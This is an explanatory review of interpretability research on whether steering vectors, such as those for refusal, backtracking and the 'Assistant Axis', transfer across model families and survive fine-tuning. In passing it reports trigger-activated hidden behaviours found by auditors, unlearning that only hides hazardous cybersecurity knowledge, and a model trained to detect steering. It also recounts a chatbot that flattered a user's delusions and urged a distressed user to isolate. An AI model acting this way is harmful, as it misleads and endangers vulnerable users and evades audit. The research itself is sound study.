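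Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between two models without using activations. They used least squares to match 100,000 rows of the models' unembedding matrices. Within the Llama 3 family, they then used the map to transfer steering vectors for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy from inside small models to a larger one. This method is convenient, but like the logit lens, it assumes that directions inside the network line up with the output vocabulary. Murphy and Brostow compared least-squares maps fitted to unembedding rows with maps fitted to J-lens vectors. Early in the network, the correlation of side effects was below 0.5 for the unembedding maps and about 0.85 for the J-lens maps.

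Even when a direction transfers, its coefficient has to be found again in the receiving model. None of these experiments reused a coefficient from the source model. Chen and colleagues recalculated it from foreign-language text in the receiving model, and Murphy and Brostow set it from the length of the receiving model's activations.

### From single words to traits and habits

Even if two models have matching directions for "dog" and "elephant", their directions for sycophancy may not match. A J-lens vector is chosen for its effect on a single word, whereas a trait affects whole responses. J-lens vectors also leave out most of a typical concept vector, so a map between models that works for words may not work for the rest of the concept vector.

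In an appendix to their study, Murphy and Brostow extracted vectors for seven personality traits from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. They transferred each vector to the other models using a rotation fitted on activations for 6,000 isolated words unrelated to the traits. For every trait they could test, the transferred vector moved the receiving model in the right direction. Its effect averaged 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 78%.

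The models' agreement on words therefore extends only partly to traits. Activations for isolated words may hardly vary with how agreeable or dishonest a response is, which would make the fit poor along those directions. Adding ordinary conversations to the fitting data might help. The missing 43% could also mean that the models represent these traits somewhat differently. Fitting the rotation on increasingly varied text could separate the two explanations by showing whether the transferred effect levels off below that of the receiving model's own vector.

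None of these experimenters transferred a vector for a reasoning habit, such as backtracking or looping, from one model to another, so whether this works is still an open question. Such vectors may be harder to transfer than those for personality traits. Reasoning models use their own special markers and learn to write traces in different styles, so a map fitted on words or web text could fail, as it did for formatting instructions. Models also seem to differ in what makes them stop reasoning, judging by the confidence experiments.

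### What happened with Gemma?

Kim and Han's classifiers, trained on the other four models, picked the right behaviour for only 16% of Gemma's prompts, when guessing would give 10%. This could mean that Gemma organises behaviours differently from those models.

Other results from the same experiment suggest a less drastic explanation: all of Gemma's prompts may be displaced by the same amount in the shared coordinates, which would put them in the wrong classes but keep their order. When choosing among ten behaviours, the classifiers recognised only 1% of Gemma's maths prompts. But a classifier that only had to separate maths from other subjects ranked a maths prompt above a non-maths prompt 97% of the time. For toxicity the two figures were 0% and 93%. Classifiers trained only on Gemma also did well on Mistral, averaging 92% on the ranking test, compared with 94% for those trained only on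 Llama. Displacement does not explain everything, since the ranking score for science on Gemma was only 56%, close to chance.

Anchor coordinates may also work poorly for Gemma. They are cosine similarities, which can be dominated by a few vector components with unusually large variation. Murphy and Brostow found such components in the J-lens vectors of Gemma-3 and of no other model family, but Kim and Han used the older Gemma-2, which may not have them.

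Other methods have had fewer problems with Gemma. Puri and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B as their dictionary and steered models in three other families from it. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison, late-layer agreement for Gemma-3 was 0.66 to 0.71, lower than for any other family but not drastically so. When they transferred word vectors to Qwen3-VL, the success rate was 91% for the three text-only sources, and their overall average implies about 75% for Gemma-3. But in their embedding study, Lee and colleagues found little similarity in how Gemma-2 models of different sizes arrange their tokens, whereas most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models closely resemble others in their family.

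Agreement among four model families is therefore not enough to assume that a name in a common vocabulary will carry over to a fifth. Researchers can check for trouble in advance without any examples of the trait. They can run the anchors or a list of words through the new model, compute the similarities between them, and compare these with the similarities in the source models. A poor match would be a warning, though a good one would not guarantee that a particular trait transfers.

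Another useful test would be to map the ten directions into Gemma-2 with a fitted rotation instead of anchors, and then steer with them. If that worked, a better map could extend the vocabulary to Gemma. If it failed while Gemma's own vectors worked, researchers would have to extract the directions again in Gemma, and "refusal" would name an extraction method rather than a direction the models share.

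## Does a direction keep its meaning when the model is trained further?

A vector saved before further training may not work the same way afterwards. However, a fine-tuned model starts from the older version's weights, so the two versions' activation coordinates normally still correspond, which is less likely between unrelated models. Researchers can therefore compare old and new vectors without fitting a map between the two versions.

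Further training can change the direction itself, so that the same examples give a different vector, and it can separately change the direction's effect on the model's output. Suppose a model's activations shift along a direction v whenever a calculation looks doubtful, and later layers respond by making the wording more hesitant. Training could change only those later layers, so that the same shift now makes the model write "Wait" and start again. The old and new vectors would have a cosine similarity of 1, but steering with v would have a new effect.

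### A backtracking vector from a model that doesn't backtrack

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. It studies Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the second model from the first by distillation, training it to imitate the reasoning traces of another model, R1. Only the distilled model backtracks, returning to earlier steps to check or replace them.

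The experimenters had the distilled model write reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the model backtracked. They averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before these sentences and subtracted the average over all sentences. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, before any "Wait" has appeared. It gave a better steering vector than the backtracking sentences did.

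They then ran the same traces through the base model and computed a second vector the same way. Both vectors worked best around layer 10 of 32. Adding each vector to each model gives four combinations.

| Vector computed from | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Distilled model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

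The base model's vector worked about as well in the distilled model as the distilled model's own vector, but neither produced any backtracking in the base model. This failure can't be due to a poor vector, because both vectors work in the distilled model.

The experimenters measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which is an imperfect measure. Without steering, GPT-4o judged that 63% of sentences with either word were backtracking. At the highest steering strength in this check, the figure was only 48%. The experimenters' own estimate was higher, at about 83%. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, but the backtracking vector had a much larger effect than noise or than vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, such as deduction. The measure could also miss corrections that the base model made in other words.

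The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and Ward and colleagues conclude that they capture the same representation. That similarity is high for vectors with 4,096 numbers, but the angle between them is still about 42 degrees. Both models also processed the same text, so some of the similarity may come from the wording of sentences that precede backtracking.

The direction's meaning in the base model is uncertain. When examined with the logit lens, the base model's vector does not directly promote "wait" or "but". It is also present in much of the distilled model's ordinary text, including places where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes happens without it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents something more abstract and is one of several signals that lead to backtracking. The direction could plausibly represent low confidence, since the vector for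 stated confidence also changed how often models backtracked.

The name "backtracking direction" would therefore be wrong for the base model, even though the vector came from that model. The name describes what the distilled model does when the vector is added. A researcher who tested the vector only on the base model would have concluded that it was unrelated to backtracking.

### Which skills were already there?

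A larger study seems to contradict this one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether steering a base model can make it reason like its trained descendant. Their answer depends on the type of training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results in its own attempts, seems mostly to teach it when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already perform. Distillation seems to add new ones. But Ward and colleagues say that their distilled model reuses what the base model already had. (Venhoff is an author of both papers.)

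For each reasoning model, the researchers trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on the average activation of each sentence in the model's reasoning traces. Each feature stands for one kind of reasoning step. With so few features, the SAEs were unusually stable. When the researchers retrained one with five different seeds, 93% of the features matched between runs.

They then trained one steering vector in the base model for each kind of step. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model, found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens, and adjusted the vectors to make the reasoning model's token more likely there. A small network, trained at the same time, chose the coefficient.

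The finished system is a hybrid. The base model writes the answer, and the reasoning model follows along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the SAE determines which kind of step the reasoning model is taking, and the base model gets the corresponding vector. The score is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5%, its descendant trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.4% and the hybrid scored 90.7%. The hybrid therefore recovered 19.2 of the 21.9 points gained through training, or about 88%. The next table gives the recovery for four of the nine pairs of models, three of which share a base model.

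| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |

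The average recovery was about 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the four distilled models, which matches their results for GSM8K and MATH-500. Including the third set of problems lowers the average to about 8%.

The vectors mattered. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the unsteered base model, and choosing the kind of step at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. But the reasoning model determined when the vectors were applied, and the vectors were trained on its tokens. "Know how to reason" therefore means that the base model can perform the steps with a good deal of help.

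The last row of the table covers the same pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied. Both studies found that steering the base Llama model failed to produce its descendant's reasoning. They disagree mainly about what counts as already present in the base model. The base model may represent the situations in which backtracking is useful, but have nothing that turns this representation into backtracking. Distillation could then add a new mechanism that responds to the old direction. Ward and colleagues emphasise the old direction, while Venhoff and colleagues emphasise the new mechanism.

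This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and other explanations are possible. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models. Recovery was also higher for the larger distilled models, perhaps because a larger base model already has more of the steps.

One set of directions may not work for every fine-tuned version of a model. The three descendants of Qwen2.5-32B have nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K, between 97% and 98%, but steering their common base model reproduces one of them far better than the other two. The experiment does not show whether the three share a direction for, say, checking a result. To find out, a researcher would have to compute the vector from the same texts in all three models and then try each vector in the other two.

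### The Assistant Axis

Chatbot training also gives a model a default character. A base model can continue text in the voice of almost any character, while a chatbot normally speaks as a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates this default character from the others, and asked whether it exists before chatbot training.

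They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions to play it with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. They then averaged the activations over the response tokens to get separate vectors for full and partial performances of the role. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model in its ordinary character.

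In all three models, the first principal component of the role vectors runs from fantastical or unconventional characters, such as the bard and the bohemian, to roles like reviewer and analyst. The ordinary Assistant lies close to one end of this line, but well inside the range on the other leading components. The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

v = average for the ordinary Assistant − average of the fully played roles

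At the middle layer, the difference of means has a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the first principal component. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means for other models, since the first component may capture something else.

To see whether the direction moves during training, Lu and colleagues ran the trained Gemma's responses through the base version of Gemma and repeated the analysis. The first three principal components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the trained model. The vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence because each role vector is an average activation, and all such averages may have a large part in common. For example, the vectors (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (100, 0), is subtracted. The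 principal components are a better test because Lu and colleagues subtracted the average before computing them. In its summary of the work, Anthropic also describes the axes of base and trained models as very similar.

Further training changed the direction's associations more than the direction itself. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from the further-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. The base models completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering toward the Assistant end made them describe supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and agreeable traits, such as friendliness or kindness. They also mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose much less often.

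In the trained models, the same axis also separates being an AI from being someone else. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen answered that it was a language model developed in China. After moderate steering away from the Assistant end of the axis, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models' prose mystical or theatrical.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits much of its character from helpful humans in the training text and acquires the association with AI later. The results fit that conclusion, but the sentence openings used in the experiment favour it. Most people who write "My job is to" are human, so a base model was unlikely to continue the sentence by mentioning being an AI. The experiment also adds a new model's vector to an old model, whereas someone who updates a model usually wants to know whether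 an old vector works in the new one.

Even so, the name "Assistant Axis" is accurate only after training. In the base models, "helpful professional" would be more accurate. The two meanings overlap enough that a user might not notice the change, whereas in the backtracking case the effect was absent before training.

### Keeping a model in character

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to follow models through long conversations. Other language models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in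 how far it moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on gradual drift over the conversation.

Their remedy, activation capping, is really a floor, the reverse of the "cap" edit. With v scaled to length 1 and a threshold τ, it is

h' = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v

Capping raises components below τ to τ and leaves the others unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data, which is also about the average for Assistant responses. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

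At these settings, the models kept their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. To test the effect on drift, Lu and colleagues replayed conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping. In one of the originals, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was developing a mind, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped version hedged instead. In another, Qwen had encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people, while the capped version gently suggested contacting them.

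These are a few selected conversations, so they don't establish a rate. The user's messages were also the same in both versions, so the capped model was answering someone who was reacting to the uncapped one. The experimenters say this did not disrupt the conversations much. It may even make the test harder, since the user kept escalating no matter what the capped model wrote.

Further training is more likely to invalidate a threshold than a direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* finds that thresholds set on English text for Qwen3-32B do not transfer to other languages, because the model's ordinary state in another language can lie at a different point on the English axis. Further training could also shift the model's ordinary state. If it moved ordinary responses from 4 to 2 on the axis, a floor of 3 that had left them unchanged would now alter nearly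 all of them, even if the axis kept the same meaning.

### Old words and neurons, new occasions

Training can also change when a direction is active without changing its meaning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space of a trained model with that of its base version. After training, words for the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared there while the model was still processing the user's message. "Fictional" appeared during the model's own responses when it played a character other than Claude, and "BUT" appeared when the experimenters started a response that went against the model's preferences.

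Nothing here suggests that "fictional" changed meaning during training. The trained model seems to apply the existing word to its own behaviour. However, J-lens vectors depend on the model's weights, so a word can become more prominent after training because the activation has changed or because the word's own vector has. Telling these apart requires reading the same activations with the lenses from before and after training.

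Gurnee and colleagues also changed the contents of the J-space deliberately. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, which it had not been trained on. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active in the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the base model because it connects the new contents to a change in behaviour.

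Single neurons show a similar pattern. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. The fine-tuning had given the models hidden or unwanted behaviours, such as one that appears only after a trigger. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

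This is encouraging for names based on neurons. "Layer 28, neuron 2760" refers to the same place before and after fine-tuning, and if the neuron keeps its function, its label remains useful. But the label doesn't indicate how often the neuron will be active afterwards. The fine-tuned models also learned narrow behaviours, and broader training, such as turning a base model into a chatbot, might change the neurons' functions more.

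### Following a direction through training

Comparing successive versions of a model can show which stage of training changed it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) does this for OLMoE and Instella, two models in which only some groups of neurons process each token. It measures each neuron's importance and correlates the results between consecutive versions. The largest change after pretraining came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. The median correlation across that step was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for Instella. Across later steps, such as training on preferences, it was above 0.99.

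This suggests that directions need more retesting after supervised fine-tuning than after the steps that follow it. The evidence is indirect, though, because a neuron can stay equally important while its effect changes, and the study does not track steering vectors.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tracks steering directions during training. A steered model writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trains on them. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the researchers repeatedly measured how closely the student's activations aligned with the vector used to steer the first model. The alignment score rose above 0.5 for every trait, and alignment was also clearly detectable when the steering vector was random. When training updated all of the student's weights instead of a small added set, the scores were lower but still above 0.3.

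Training data can therefore push a model along a direction even if the text never mentions the trait. This shifts the baseline (coefficient 0) to which a saved vector is added. If an update has moved the activations 2 units toward cheerfulness, adding 3 more takes them to 5, so a coefficient that used to work well may now be too strong.

A direction can also stay in place while its effect fades. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) takes models with steering built into their weights and trains them further. Steered behaviour sometimes weakened, even though training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit across 20 runs, and 0.09% on average. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random directions, but almost none of that change pointed back toward the original weights. Other parts of the model must have compensated. Checking that the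 edit is still in the weights is therefore not enough to show that it still works.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) shows how fine-tuning can redirect a vector's effect. The experimenters fine-tuned a model to detect when someone had added a steering vector to its activations. For the model before and after fine-tuning, they fitted a simple map that predicts how an added vector changes activations later in the model. The two maps were about equally accurate on new vectors, with cosine similarities between predicted and actual changes of 0.79 before fine-tuning and 0.83 after, but they predicted different directions. The fine-tuned model reported steering when the experimenters added the change predicted for it, but not when they added the change predicted for the base model. Comparing activations only at the layer where the vector was added would not have revealed this difference.

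### What to test after an update

Users can best prepare for an update by keeping the old model, the texts that produced the vector, and outputs at several coefficients. After the update, they can run the same texts through the new version, recompute the vector and compare it with the old one by cosine similarity. This takes little time, but the experiments with built-in steering show that high similarity is not enough to establish that the direction has kept its meaning.

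The next test is to add the old vector and the recomputed one to both the old and the new model, as in the backtracking experiment. If both vectors work in the old model and neither works in the new one, extracting the vector again from the same texts won't help, because the new model no longer responds to the direction in the same way. If only the recomputed vector works in the new model, the direction has moved and the user can replace the old vector. Both models also need to be tested without steering and with random vectors of the same length, because the update may have changed the model's ordinary behaviour or made it more sensitive to any disturbance.

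Coefficients and thresholds need a separate check. The user should measure the typical length of the new activations and where ordinary responses now lie along the direction, then try a range of strengths again. For a floor like the one on the Assistant Axis, the user should also recalculate τ in every language the model will use.

Finally, someone has to read the steered text, because an automatic helpfulness score could stay the same even if the steered character changed from a human consultant to an AI assistant. Close reading is likely to be most useful for the kinds of text the new training concentrated on. For example, after distillation on reasoning traces, a vector that once only made the wording hesitant might now make the model restart a calculation.
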